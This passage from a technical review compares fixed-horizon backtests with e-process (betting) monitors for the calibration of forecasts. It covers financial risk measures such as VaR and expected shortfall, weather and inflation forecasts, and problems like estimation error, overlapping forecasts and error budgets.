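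A supervisor can't arrange the horizon around a crisis in this way. If the same monitor had started in March 2008, its first full window would have ended in late February 2009, more than five months after Lehman's collapse. If a four-year period had ended in December 2008, the monitor would have had about three months to react. The historical results therefore show that the monitor can detect a crisis-sized failure from a good starting position, but they don't give the probability of detection from an arbitrary start date.

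Wells Fargo's purchase of Wachovia can't explain an alarm before October 2008, because the bank agreed to it only that month, after Lehman had collapsed. Dimitriadis and Hoga date the purchase to early 2008 and include it in their explanation for Wells Fargo because it expanded the bank's mortgage lending.

Three crises are also a small sample, and the results for the five banks are not fifteen independent tests, because the same events hit all of them. Each crisis included a sharp rise in volatility, which causes the kind of fault the detectors find most easily. None of the periods tests a forecaster who becomes slightly too optimistic over several quiet years, and neither do the study's simulations, where the fault begins on a single day.

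### The cost of a late alarm

Choosing a monitor requires comparing its detection rate with those of alternatives and considering the consequences of errors. Detection rates from different studies are hard to compare directly. For example, Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, found that an e-process detected 75% of flawed 1% VaR forecasts within 500 days, but those forecasts used a normal distribution instead of a skewed, heavy-tailed one, and the monitor had no fixed end date.

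The choice of α also involves a trade-off between false alarms and detection. With the counting rule for a 5% VaR, lowering the critical value from 24 violations to 23 raises the accumulated probability of a false alarm over 1,000 days from 3.7% to about 7%. The chance that a full window after the simulated break triggers an alarm rises from 74% to about 80%, and many alarms come some days earlier. A bank that can check its model in an afternoon would accept the extra false alarms, but a supervisor who raises capital requirements after every alarm might not.

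Dimitriadis and Hoga do not account for the harm done by a missed or late alarm, so their results can't show which of the two is right. An alarm three weeks into a crisis and one eleven months into it count equally in a detection rate, although the first may come in time for a bank to raise more capital and the second almost certainly will not.

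## Monitoring without a fixed end date

A fixed-horizon monitor needs an end date because its critical value depends on how many chances there are for a false alarm. An e-process instead bounds its error using the fact that nobody can expect to profit from fair bets. Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets against the bank's 5% figure every evening, at odds that would be fair if the figure were ideal. In that case the tester's money would not tend to grow, so a large fortune is evidence that the forecasts are wrong.

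### A bet against the forecaster

An e-value is the payoff of one such bet per dollar staked. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. To construct one, the tester chooses a rival probability q for a violation. Each dollar then pays q/p after a violation and (1 − q)/(1 − p) after any other day. If the forecast is ideal, the expected payoff is

p · q/p + (1 − p) · (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

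With p = 0.05 and a bet on q = 0.10, a violation doubles the tester's money and any other day multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. The tester reinvests everything, so after T days with S violations the fortune is

M_T = 2^S × 0.947^(T − S).

This running product is an e-process. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data.

At the 5% level, the tester raises an alarm when the fortune reaches $20. After 250 days, the fortune is $18.60 with 22 violations and $39 with 23, so an alarm requires 23 violations, compared with the 12.5 expected. With a typical sound record of 12 or 13 violations, the tester has one or two cents left. The table gives the number of violations required at other dates.

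| Days since the start | Expected violations | Violations needed for $20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 | 12 |
| 250 | 12.5 | 23 |
| 500 | 25 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 77 |

The counting rule with a fixed horizon of 1,000 days needs 24 violations by day 250 to trigger. The e-process is slightly easier to trigger on that day, even though its guarantee has no end date.

### Why the threshold holds for ever

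Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, under the null hypothesis, such a process has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. To see why, suppose the tester quits on reaching 1/α or on day n, whichever comes first. Every bet was fair, so the expected fortune on quitting is at most 1. The fortune is at least 1/α in the histories with an alarm and never negative in the others, so

1 ≥ P(alarm by day n) × 1/α.

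The probability of an alarm by day n is therefore at most α. Since n was arbitrary, the same bound holds for ever.

The proof uses only the expected payoff given the past, so it does not require the distribution of the payoffs. The bet can change from day to day, provided that the tester chooses it before seeing the outcome. The method therefore works for a rain forecaster whose stated probability changes daily. The tester replaces p with that day's probability and does not need to simulate the weather or draw random numbers.

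In the example, the alarm always comes on a violation, which doubles a fortune that was still below $20, so the fortune at the alarm is between $20 and $40. If the forecaster is sound and no alarm ever comes, the fortune shrinks towards zero, so the histories with an alarm must account for the whole expected value of $1. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore between 1/40 and 1/20, or 2.5% and 5%, so this simple bet uses at least half of the allowed error.

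### Small faults and late faults

Roughly speaking, the tester makes money only if the rival probability is closer to the truth than the forecast is. If violations occur on 10% of days, a bet on 10% brings the fortune to $20 after 145 to 179 days on average. If they occur on 7% of days, the same bet loses money in the long run, because it breaks even at 7.2%. A bet on 7% would make money, but it would take about 800 days or more on average to reach $20.

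A fault that begins late is even harder to detect. After 750 days of ideal forecasts, the tester typically has a few millionths of a dollar left. If the violation rate then doubles, the tester needs roughly another 750 days to win back the losses and reach $20.

The tester can avoid this by keeping some money in reserve. Suppose the tester plans to monitor for four years, divides the dollar into four stakes of 25 cents, and starts betting with a new one each year. If the fault begins after 750 days, the last stake has not been used yet. It has to grow 80-fold to reach $20 on its own, which takes at most about 246 days of betting on average. Without an end date, the yearly stakes have to shrink so that infinitely many of them add up to $1, for instance 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. The fourth stake is then 5 cents and has to grow 400-fold, which takes up to 324 days on average. In this example,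 removing the end date raises the upper bound on the average time by about 78 days.

### Learning the bet from past forecasts

A tester rarely knows in advance what is wrong with a forecaster, so Arnold and colleagues estimate the rival distribution from the forecaster's record. If the forecasts are calibrated, each PIT is uniform between 0 and 1 given the earlier ones. The tester can therefore use any probability density f on this interval as the bet. The payoff is f at the observed PIT, and its expected value under calibration is 1, the area under f.

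Each day, Arnold and colleagues fit f to all the earlier PITs and use it to bet on the next one. They recommend the beta distributions, a two-parameter family whose densities can slope up or down or form a hump or a U. These shapes cover the usual patterns from forecasts that are biased, too narrow or too wide. A kernel density estimate, which adds up small bumps placed at each past PIT, can take more complicated shapes but needs more data. With either method, they don't bet on the first ten forecasts. They also keep part of the money out of each bet, because a single payoff of zero would otherwise leave the tester with nothing to bet.

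For ensemble forecasts, the payoff is the number of possible ranks times the rival probability of the observed rank. A tester could use the past frequency of each rank as its rival probability, adding one imaginary observation per rank to avoid zeros. In simulations with 21 ranks and 360 forecasts, this method had little power because the frequencies were too uncertain. Choosing the rival probabilities from a smooth two-parameter family did better than both this method and the standard chi-square test.

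For quantile forecasts, Arnold and colleagues have only a lower and an upper bound on each PIT. They bet that the lower bound will be too high and that the upper bound will be too low, and average the two payoffs. This average is a valid e-value no matter how the two bounds depend on each other.

Arnold and colleagues also compared the PIT e-processes with an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test run once, after 360 forecasts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected bias more often, while the e-processes were better at detecting forecasts that were too narrow or too wide. The e-processes could raise an alarm on any day, but when only their values on the last day were counted, they rejected bad forecasts less often than the ordinary tests.

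### Weather forecasts at 22 German stations

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rainfall at 22 German weather stations, one to three days ahead. The forecasts came from the 50-run ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and were statistically corrected using data up to 2008. The test period ran from 2009 to March 2014, with the first year reserved for estimating the initial bet.

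At Helgoland, an island in the North Sea, evidence against the calibration of the one-day temperature forecasts grew in the first half of most years and stalled in the second. Temperatures from January to June were often higher than forecast, while the forecasts for July to December were fairly well calibrated. The correction had separate parameters for April to September and for October to March, so it could not capture this pattern.

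At Schwerin, the e-process for the one-day wind forecasts had passed 10 million by the end of 2011, but it ended close to zero. The forecasts were biased in one direction until the end of 2011 and in the other direction afterwards. The two errors nearly cancelled in the PIT histogram for the whole period, which was almost flat. The bets had been fitted to the old bias, so the e-process fell once the bias reversed.

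By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 10 million with calibrated forecasts is at most one in ten million. Schwerin was selected from 198 combinations of station, variable and lead time, but a Bonferroni correction for all of them still gives a chance of at most about one in 50,000. The low final value showed only that past errors had stopped predicting new ones, and was not evidence that the forecasts had become calibrated.

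### Betting on value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, write the bet in a form that also works for expected shortfall (ES). Each day the tester stakes a fraction λ of their money on a payoff X and keeps the rest, which multiplies the money by 1 − λ + λX. For value-at-risk (VaR), X is 1/p after a violation and 0 otherwise. With p = 5% and λ = 1/19, this is the same as the earlier bet on a 10% violation rate.

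For ES, the payoff is

X = (loss − VaR) / (p × (ES − VaR))

if the loss exceeds VaR, and 0 otherwise. Take again the two banks with a VaR of $2 million, an ES of $3 million and very different tails. The first bank's violations all cost about $3 million, so each pays 20. The second bank's violations pay 2 nine times out of ten, for a loss of $2.1 million, and 182 the tenth time, for a loss of $11.1 million. The average payoff on a violation day is 20 for both banks, so the average over all days is 1. The e-process can therefore use the same threshold for both, because its guarantee depends only on the mean.

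The full size of an extreme loss also counts. In the earlier example of a forecast that leaves out a small chance of a $1 billion loss, the cumulative violation on the day of the loss is at most 1. The payoff here is almost 20,000, so a tester who stakes 1% of their money multiplies it by about 200.

The method detects only understated ES. Wang and colleagues call testing for overstated ES very challenging. No matter how long a bank has had only small losses, a small probability of a huge loss could still justify its high forecast.

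The null hypothesis also requires the VaR forecast to be exactly right, while the ES forecast may be too high. Overstating both is not always safe. Suppose a bank's true VaR is $2 million and losses beyond it exceed it by an exponentially distributed amount with mean $1 million, so the true ES is $3 million. If the bank cautiously reports a VaR of $2.9 million and the correct ES, the expected payoff is about 4, and the tester will probably raise an alarm. The report implies that losses beyond $2.9 million exceed it by only $0.1 million on average, when the true average is $1 million. Wang and colleagues show that the payoff remains fair if the bank overstates both VaR and the gap between VaR and ES.

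### How much to stake

Wang and colleagues choose λ each day from the past payoffs X. Their approximate rule is

λ = Σ(X − 1) / Σ(X − 1)²,

limited to between 0 and 1/2. If past payoffs have averaged 1 or less, λ is zero and the money stays where it is. A tester who follows this rule therefore loses far less during good years than one who always bets on 10%.

The tester can calculate the past payoffs from the forecasts the bank actually issued, or apply today's forecast to all the past losses. The second method gives a large stake when today's forecast is unusually low compared with past losses. Neither method is always better, so Wang and colleagues recommend putting half the money on each.

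A bank could try to exploit the rule by overstating its risk for years before starting to understate it. Wang and colleagues suggest calculating λ only from the last 250 or 500 days, so that the cautious years no longer affect it. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) simulates a related problem in which volatility rose and fell but the forecaster assumed it was constant. With a 50-day memory, the e-process reached 20 within 1,000 days in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 2.8% when it used the whole record. When the forecaster understated risk by the same amount every day, the e-process reached 20 slightly less often with the 50-day memory, in 91.9% of simulations compared with 95.3%.

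Wang and colleagues propose graded alarms at 2, 5 and 10, similar to the zones of the Basel traffic light. By Ville's inequality, the probabilities of a false alarm at these levels are at most 50%, 20% and 10%. In their simulations of 500 trading days with correct forecasts of the 2.5% ES, the actual rates were 11.9%, 1.7% and 0.5%. Forecasts that wrongly assumed normally distributed shocks triggered the alarm at 10 in 88% of simulations, after 247 days on average.

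On the NASDAQ data, with monitoring from January 2005, Wang and colleagues' recommended e-process for the normal forecasts reached 2 in late February 2007 and 10 about eight months later, both before the crash of 2008. A supervisor could have begun asking questions when it reached 2, without treating that as proof.

### Expected shortfall without a VaR forecast

Some banks may report only an ES. The simplest test counts losses above the ES forecast, which should occur on at most a share p of days, but it does not detect extreme losses that have become larger without becoming more frequent. The tester also cannot simply estimate the missing VaR. Under a correct ES forecast, the expected payoff is exactly 1 when the VaR is right and above 1 when it is wrong, so any error in the estimate gives the tester an unfair advantage.

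*E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* handles missing VaR forecasts by running the e-process for every plausible VaR and reporting the smallest value. If the true VaR is among the candidates, this value cannot exceed the one for the true VaR, so the guarantee still holds. For financial data, the candidates are VaR paths from an AR-GARCH model, a standard model in which the mean and volatility depend on past losses. One path must match the true VaR throughout, but the model's shocks need not be independent or follow a particular distribution.

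Taking the smallest value costs evidence, and the guarantee now depends on a model of how VaR moves.

### Monitoring for a change in calibration

The monitors described so far raise an alarm when forecasts are miscalibrated. A company that knows its model is slightly miscalibrated and accepts this may want an alarm only if the miscalibration changes. Farran (2026) designed PITMonitor for this purpose in *When Your Model Stops Working*. Its null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which need not be uniform.

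PITMonitor ranks each new PIT among all the PITs so far. If the new one is the 30th smallest of 100, the monitor converts its rank into a random number between 0.29 and 0.30. Under the null hypothesis every rank is equally likely, so these numbers are uniform, and the tester can bet against uniformity. Farran bets using a 100-bin histogram of the earlier numbers.

Because nobody knows when a change will occur, PITMonitor spreads its weight over all possible starting days, giving day τ a weight of 1/(τ(τ + 1)). These weights add up to 1. Day 2,500 gets a weight of about one six-millionth, so the evidence for a change starting that day has to grow about 125-million-fold to reach the threshold of 20 on its own.

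Farran compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from river, a software library for data streams, all at their default settings. The detectors monitored a neural network's forecasts on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt, gradual, or confined to a part of the input space that expanded in three steps. The table shows PITMonitor and the three other detectors with the fewest false alarms.

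| Detector | False alarms before the change | Mean delay, abrupt | Mean delay, gradual | Mean delay, expanding | Expanding changes detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 | 96.2% |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 | 99.1% |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 | 52.5% |
| DDM | 9.2% | 405 | 666 | 2,050 | 22.0% |

PITMonitor kept its false alarm rate within its 5% limit and detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. The other four detectors, HDDM_W, EDDM, KSWIN and Page-Hinkley, raised false alarms in 90% to 100% of streams. These are the rates a user would get with the library's default settings, and better settings might have reduced them.

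ADWIN, which compares older and newer data in a window of adaptive length, had fewer false alarms than PITMonitor and shorter delays in all three scenarios. Its guarantee covers each window separately, so its 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to the 2,500 observations of this benchmark, while PITMonitor's 5% limit holds however long monitoring continues. ADWIN would still have been the better choice for a stream of known length similar to this one.

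The benchmark also doesn't test PITMonitor's main advantage, that it can detect a loss of calibration when the model is as accurate as before. In all three scenarios, the relationship the network had learned changes, so its errors grow and detectors that monitor errors can respond.

PITMonitor tests for changes in calibration, so it raises an alarm when calibration improves as well as when it gets worse, and it does not detect a forecaster who has been equally bad from the start. It can also miss a late change, because it ranks each new PIT against the earlier ones. Once enough of those come from after the change, new ones no longer look unusual.

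### How conservative are e-processes?

Oestmann and Dickhaus measured the conservatism that Dimitriadis and Hoga criticise, using correct forecasts of the 1% ES for normally distributed losses. Over 1,000 days, the e-process reached 20 in 0.16% of 10,000 simulations, although the guarantee allows up to 5%. For heavy-tailed losses, the rate was 0.11%.

The constant bet on 10% has a false alarm probability of at least 2.5%, so the threshold alone doesn't explain this. More likely, the tester bets very little while the forecasts look sound, so the fortune stays near $1 and most of the allowed error is left for later years. Wang and colleagues report that the error can come close to α in very long samples.

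One remedy is to lower the threshold. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend replacing 1/α with 1/√α − 1, a rule the statistician Glenn Shafer suggested. At the 5% level, this lowers the threshold from 20 to about 3.5. The e-process reached this lower threshold in 3.7% of the simulations with correct forecasts. The next table shows how many days the e-process needed for an 80% chance of detection, for 5% VaR and ES forecasts of normally distributed losses.

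| Fault | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VaR and ES both 20% too low | 197 days | 355 days |
| VaR and ES both 10% too low | 974 days | 1,610 days |
| VaR correct, gap between VaR and ES half its true size | 722 days | 1,223 days |

The full guarantee therefore required 65% to 80% more data. But the 3.7% applies only to 1,000 days. For a monitor that runs forever with a threshold of 3.5, Ville's inequality guarantees only that the false alarm probability is at most 29%.

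*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) derives the threshold from the highest values the e-process reaches in independent histories generated under the null hypothesis. This is the fixed-horizon method with an e-process as the detector. It restores a proven error bound, but the bound holds only up to the horizon. The designer also has to be able to generate such histories, which is possible for violations and PITs but not for ES without a full forecast distribution.

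### A direct comparison

Wang and colleagues compared their e-processes with Hoga and Demetrescu's fixed-horizon monitor on the same simulated losses. They used Hoga and Demetrescu's design, in which volatility becomes more persistent on some day within a 250-day horizon. Both methods monitored forecasts of 5% VaR and ES at the 5% significance level. The e-processes used a threshold of 20, and the monitor used a 50-day window. The fixed-horizon monitor detected the fault more often, and the e-processes took up to 30 days longer.

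This supports Dimitriadis and Hoga, with some reservations. A guarantee with no time limit is least useful over a one-year horizon. The detection rates also include alarms raised before the change, some of which may be due to errors in the forecasts' estimated parameters.

Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed-horizon monitor's stronger assumptions, since it uses volatility estimated from a model of the losses as well as the forecasts. This explanation is convincing for ES but weaker for VaR, where a fixed-horizon monitor can work from the violations alone, without a model. For VaR, the known end date and the monitor's sensitivity to clusters of violations probably matter more.

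Wang and colleagues say that traditional methods often have better power when the sample size is fixed and the bank supplies an accurate model to test along with its forecasts. They recommend e-processes when one of these conditions is not met, which they consider more realistic.

Dimitriadis and Hoga also object that existing e-value methods for VaR and ES do not extend to systemic risk measures. For CoVaR, an extension seems possible in principle but missing from the literature. With both levels at 5%, an ideal forecast gives each day a 0.25% chance of a joint exceedance, a 4.75% chance of a market violation alone and a 95% chance of neither. A tester can assign rival probabilities to these three outcomes and bet as before. If the rival probability of a joint exceedance is 1%, for example, such a day quadruples the tester's money. No published study compares the performance of this bet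 with that of Dimitriadis and Hoga's monitor.

### When each approach fits

A fixed horizon suits a supervisor who reviews banks over set periods and receives violations or tail PITs, because simulated critical values then use almost all of the allowed error. Its detectors can also react to clusters of violations and to forecasts that are too cautious. An e-process detects such faults only if it bets on them. The bet on 10% in the worked example gives the same result whatever the order of the violations, so it cannot detect clustering.

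An e-process is a better choice than a fixed-horizon monitor if nobody can say when monitoring will end, or if the decision to continue will depend on the results. The tester can keep the accumulated evidence and continue, but would have to restart a fixed-horizon monitor. E-processes also suit ES forecasts issued without a predictive distribution, and yes-or-no forecasts whose stated probability changes every day.

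One organisation can use different methods for different forecasts. Valentin used an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a fixed set of weather forecasts but an e-value monitor for a robot's estimates of its own position, which arrive while the robot is moving.

A bank can also run the counting rule and an e-process together and split the allowed error between them. If the forecaster is sound, the counting rule that raises an alarm at 24 violations in 250 days has a 3.7% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 days. An e-process with a threshold of 100 adds at most 1% for all time, so by Boole's inequality the chance of a false alarm from either monitor over those 1,000 days is at most 4.7%. The higher threshold slows detection. If violations occur on 10% of days from the start, the e-process that bets on a 10% rate takes 223 to 257 days on average to reach 100, compared with 145 to 179 days to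 reach 20.

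## When the guarantee fails, and what to do after an alarm

The bounds on false alarms are guaranteed only when the forecaster knows the true distribution, each outcome arrives before the next forecast, and the user keeps to the plan made on the first day. Real monitoring often breaks these conditions, and when any one of them fails, even a competent forecaster can trigger alarms far more often than α allows.

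### Estimated parameters

Forecasters estimate their models from past data, so even a correct model gives slightly wrong figures. Suppose losses come from one unchanging distribution, and a bank sets its 5% figure once, at the loss that 5% of the past E days exceeded. With E = 1,000, chance variation in those days typically makes the true violation rate differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points.

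This error stays the same every day, so a longer test is more likely to find it. In an ordinary two-sided 5% test on the next n days, the variance of the standardised violation count is about 1 + n/E instead of 1. Over 1,000 days, this has the following effect.

| Days of data behind the figure | Chance that a 5% test rejects |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 6% |
| 4,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 17% |
| 500 | 26% |
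| 250 | 38% |

Barendse, Kole and van Dijk (2019), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error*, found distortions of the same size for realistic models of changing volatility. Their tests at the 5% level rejected correct models up to 36% of the time, and the problem was worst when the test period was long relative to the estimation sample. Estimation error also affects monitors. In Dimitriadis and Hoga's simulations, estimating a correct model on a short sample doubled the alarm rate to 20%.

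Refitting the model reduces this distortion. If the bank in the example recalculates its figure every evening from all past losses, each new loss is equally likely to take any rank among the losses so far, whatever the earlier ranks were. Violations are then independent and have the right probability (apart from rounding), so the distortion disappears. Real losses don't come from one unchanging distribution, so refitting won't remove the distortion exactly. But the formulas of Barendse and colleagues show a similar contrast for models in general. The part of the extra variance that comes from estimation error alone grows in proportion to the length of the test if the bank fits the model once, and levels off if the bank keeps refitting it.

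Whether an alarm caused by estimation error is a false alarm depends on what the monitor should judge. Dimitriadis and Hoga don't adjust their critical values for estimation error, because they judge the forecast itself, whatever model and data produced it. On this view, a forecaster with a good model and too little data issues bad forecasts, and the alarm is correct. A supervisor who uses the forecasts to set capital requirements has good reason to agree.

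A bank that wants to know whether to abandon its model needs a monitor that makes allowance for estimation error. Hoga and Demetrescu, who also prefer to judge the forecasts, derive one for expected shortfall, using a detector that sums squared autocorrelations of cumulative violations. In large samples, its maximum over the monitoring period behaves like the largest value, for s between m/n and 1, of

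Σⱼ [Wⱼ(s)/√s + Zⱼ]²,

with one term for each lag j. The Brownian motions Wⱼ represent chance during monitoring. The Zⱼ are normal random variables that represent the estimation error. They don't depend on s because the bank estimates the model only once, and their variance is proportional to n/E, so they vanish if the estimation sample is much longer than the monitoring period. The designer estimates this variance from the estimation sample, simulates W and Z together and reads off a higher critical value.

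The theory requires a model of the whole loss distribution, which rules out models that forecast only a quantile, such as Engle and Manganelli's. It is also a large-sample result, so Hoga and Demetrescu outline a bootstrap as an alternative. The designer generates artificial histories covering the estimation and monitoring periods, re-estimates the model on each, calculates the PITs and cumulative violations, and records the detector's value. The critical value comes from the distribution of these values. Hoga and Demetrescu do not prove that the bootstrap is valid, and it requires stable data, a condition that is hard to meet in the crises that monitors are meant to detect.

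Allowing for estimation error also reduces power. The corrected backtests of Barendse and colleagues rejected correct models at most 15% of the time, but their rejection rates for wrong models were up to 10 to 15 percentage points lower than those of the standard tests. When they tested forecasts for the FTSE 100 share index, the correction often raised p-values from below 5% or 10% to well above those levels. This happened less during the financial crisis, when the evidence against the models was stronger.

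### Forecasts that overlap

A central bank that forecasts inflation twelve months ahead issues a new forecast every month, long before the outcome of the previous one is known. Two successive forecasts have eleven months in common, so surprises in those months affect both. If energy prices jump in June, every forecast whose twelve months include June is likely to be too low. The PITs of ideal forecasts are still uniform, but neighbouring ones are similar.

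Suppose each twelve-month error is the sum of twelve independent monthly surprises of equal size. Errors k months apart then have correlation (12 − k)/12, and the average error over a long record has twelve times the variance it would have if errors were independent. An ordinary 5% test for bias that ignores this correlation rejects an unbiased forecaster 57% of the time.

For forecasts h steps ahead, Arnold and colleagues therefore require each PIT to be uniform only given the PITs from at least h steps earlier. They split the forecasts into h interleaved streams, as described earlier, with all January forecasts in one stream, all February forecasts in another, and so on. Within a stream, each outcome arrives by the time the forecaster issues the next forecast, so they can run a separate e-process on each stream and average the e-processes.

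This average is a valid e-value on any date chosen in advance, but not on a date the tester chooses during monitoring. In the eleventh month of a forecast, eleven of the twelve monthly price changes are already public, so a tester can guess the PIT and stop just before it reduces the evidence. Arnold and colleagues show that the average remains valid if the tester also includes the next h − 1 outcomes after deciding to stop. To raise an alarm immediately, the tester needs to apply the modified threshold described earlier to the average of the streams' highest values. At the 1% level, that threshold is about 300 for three-month forecasts, 490 at six months and 680 at twelve, instead of 100.

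A fixed-horizon monitor can also use the streams. For a ten-day VaR, the violations within each of the ten streams are independent, so a bank can simulate a critical value for one stream and test each stream at level α/10. The strict level and the small number of outcomes per stream both reduce power.

Grob and colleagues used the modified threshold in their August 2026 study of inflation forecasts. Their euro area sample has 175 one-month forecasts, but splitting the twelve-month forecasts leaves only about 14 outcomes in each stream. The monitor still detected the largest failures. During the financial crisis, the evidence against the US forecasts of their Bayesian vector autoregressions reached values between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶, depending on the model and horizon. In the euro area, the evidence against one of these models' three-month forecasts crossed the threshold by mid-2021, early in the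 inflation surge.

Smaller failures took longer to detect at long horizons. Grob and colleagues also tested a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors. Evidence against the calibration of its three-month US forecasts rose steeply in 2008–2009, but strong evidence against the six-month forecasts accumulated only in 2021.

Grob and colleagues compared their results with an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For US forecasts that assume inflation will stay where it is, the test gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.005 at the longer horizons, where the e-process gave little evidence of miscalibration. They attribute the difference to the e-process's loss of power. But the ordinary test assumes independent PITs, and overlapping forecasts make its p-values too small, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much power the e-process lost.

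### The right average with clustered violations

Some forecasters promise only that violations will occur on 5% of days in the long run. Suppose a bank's figure fails on 2.5% of days in calm years and 15% in turbulent ones. If one year in five is turbulent, the average is exactly 5%. A turbulent year brings about 37 violations, so a rule that raises an alarm at 24 violations in 250 days will almost certainly do so that year. Over four years, the chance of at least one turbulent year is 59% if the years are independent, compared with a 3.7% chance of an alarm for an ideal forecaster.

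E-processes have the same problem, because a bet on violations is fair only if their probability is 5% given the past. Setting a critical value to test only the long-run average would require a model of how violations cluster. One sign of this failure is alarms during turbulent periods while the violation rate over the whole record stays near 5%.

These alarms are useful to a bank's supervisor, but a rolling monitor is the wrong tool for a user who cares only about the long-run rate. The supervisor and the forecaster should agree on the standard before monitoring starts, because a forecaster who has received an alarm will be tempted to say that the promise was only about the average.

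### Models that learn during monitoring

A monitor that checks forecasts against their stated probabilities keeps its guarantee even if the forecaster updates the model every day. Monitors like Farran's instead rank each new value among the earlier ones. Their guarantee assumes that the values are exchangeable, and a model that learns can break this assumption.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Premise Is the Problem* with three published forecasting models. They corrected the models' 96-step forecasts with a small adapter that kept learning from recent errors. A monitor of Farran's type, set to raise an alarm at the 5% level, tracked the same errors. On five public data series with no artificial faults, it raised at least one alarm in every one of the 135 runs.

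To find the cause, Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changed, and the monitor raised an alarm in 60 of 60 runs. The adapter was still learning how noisy the data were, which made the scaled errors drift upwards. New errors therefore ranked high among the old ones, which triggered the false alarms. When they held the noise estimate fixed, the monitor raised an alarm in between one and three of 60 runs.

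The overlap between successive 96-step outcomes, which share 95 of their 96 values, was a separate cause. In simulations where the forecaster knew the truth and learned nothing, overlap alone raised the number of runs with an alarm from 2 or 3 of 60 to 58 or 59. Testing only every 96th forecast solved the problem in these simulations. On the real data, the errors of the original models without any adapter also triggered alarms in every run when Han and colleagues pooled all 96 steps, so learning wasn't necessary for the failure.

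Learning can also hide a real fault. After a lasting change in the data, the adapter corrected most of the error within 96 steps. A detector that tracked the adapter's errors raised no alarm within 960 steps in any of 45 runs. The same detector, applied to the original model's errors, raised alarms in 28 of the 45 runs and in none of the matching runs without a change.

The simplest remedy is to monitor a frozen copy of the model alongside the live one. An alarm on the frozen copy shows that the data have changed, and ordinary calibration tests on the live forecasts show whether the model has adapted. Han and colleagues tested one adapter at a single forecast length, so their alarm rates may not carry over to other systems. But any monitor that ranks new errors among old ones can lose its guarantee if the errors depend on each other or the model is still learning.

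### Changes of plan

Users often want to change a monitor halfway, for example by shortening the window after a bad month. If they keep the old critical value, the overall false alarm probability is no longer bounded. The conditional rejection probability principle from clinical trials is one valid way to make such a change, and *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) connects it to e-processes. The user calculates the probability, given the data so far, that the original monitor will raise a false alarm in the remaining time. The user may then switch to any monitor whose false alarm probability from that day on is no higher.

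The rule that raises an alarm after three violations in a row has a 2.9% chance of a false alarm over a planned horizon of 250 days. If a bank reaches day 150 without an alarm and has no violation that day, the chance of a false alarm in the remaining 100 days is 1.2%. The bank may then replace the rule with any other that has at most a 1.2% chance of a false alarm. If it originally allowed a 5% chance, it also has 2.1 unused percentage points. Together, these let it continue with the same rule until about day 430, compared with day 433 if it had planned for the longest possible period from the start.

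A bank that joins midway needs its own share of α, which the supervisor should have reserved on the first day. Dropping a bank can't add false alarms, but a supervisor who drops banks as their counts rise will miss real faults.

If a loss becomes known late, say after five days, the forecaster issues the next few forecasts without knowing it, so violations can depend on each other, as with overlapping forecasts. The monitor should process outcomes in the order of the forecasts and wait for missing ones. Counting a missing day as a day without a violation is dangerous, because a bank in trouble may report its worst losses last.

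Statistical offices also revise economic data. Suppose a forecaster issues ideal forecasts of the first published inflation figure, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and later revisions add independent changes with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the tester uses the revised figures, the outcome falls outside the forecast's 90% range 14% of the time instead of 10%. The tester should decide in advance which release to use. Recalculating the whole record after every revision also creates more chances for the detector to cross its critical value.

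### Restarts and the error budget

Restarting a fixed-horizon monitor with the same α each time it ends without an alarm raises the overall chance of a false alarm. At 5% per period, a calibrated forecaster has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after ten periods and a 64% chance after twenty.

The user can limit the total by dividing α among the periods. The table compares three plans over four periods of 1,000 days for the rule that counts violations of a 5% figure in 250-day windows. The last column gives the chance that a full window triggers an alarm in the fourth period if violations occur on 10% of days.

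| Plan | Violations needed in periods 1 to 4 | Chance of any false alarm | Chance of an alarm in period 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% in every period | 24, 24, 24, 24 | about 14% | 61% |
| 1.25% in every period | 26, 26, 26, 26 | about 4% | 45% |
| 2.5%, then half as much each time | 25, 26, 27, 28 | about 3% | 29% |

Equal shares are best if the user knows how many periods there will be. Halving works for any number of periods, but later periods get almost nothing. A slower schedule gives period j the share α/(j(j + 1)), the same weights that Farran uses for possible starting days. The tenth period then gets 0.045%, about nine times as much as under halving. With either schedule, the monitor has less power in later periods.

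The false-alarm budget also depends on whether the guarantee covers the bank or each model. If the supervisor promises a bank at most a 5% chance of ever receiving a false alarm, all monitoring periods must share that 5%, including those that begin after the bank replaces its model. If the promise applies to each model separately, a new model gets a new budget.

### Reading an alarm

The first step after an alarm is to check the data, since a wrong sign or a missing day can produce violations. The next step is to see which detector crossed its critical value and which of its parts was responsible. In Dimitriadis and Hoga's detector, a high rate part means there were too many or too few violations, and the user has to check which. A high clustering part means the model reacts too slowly.

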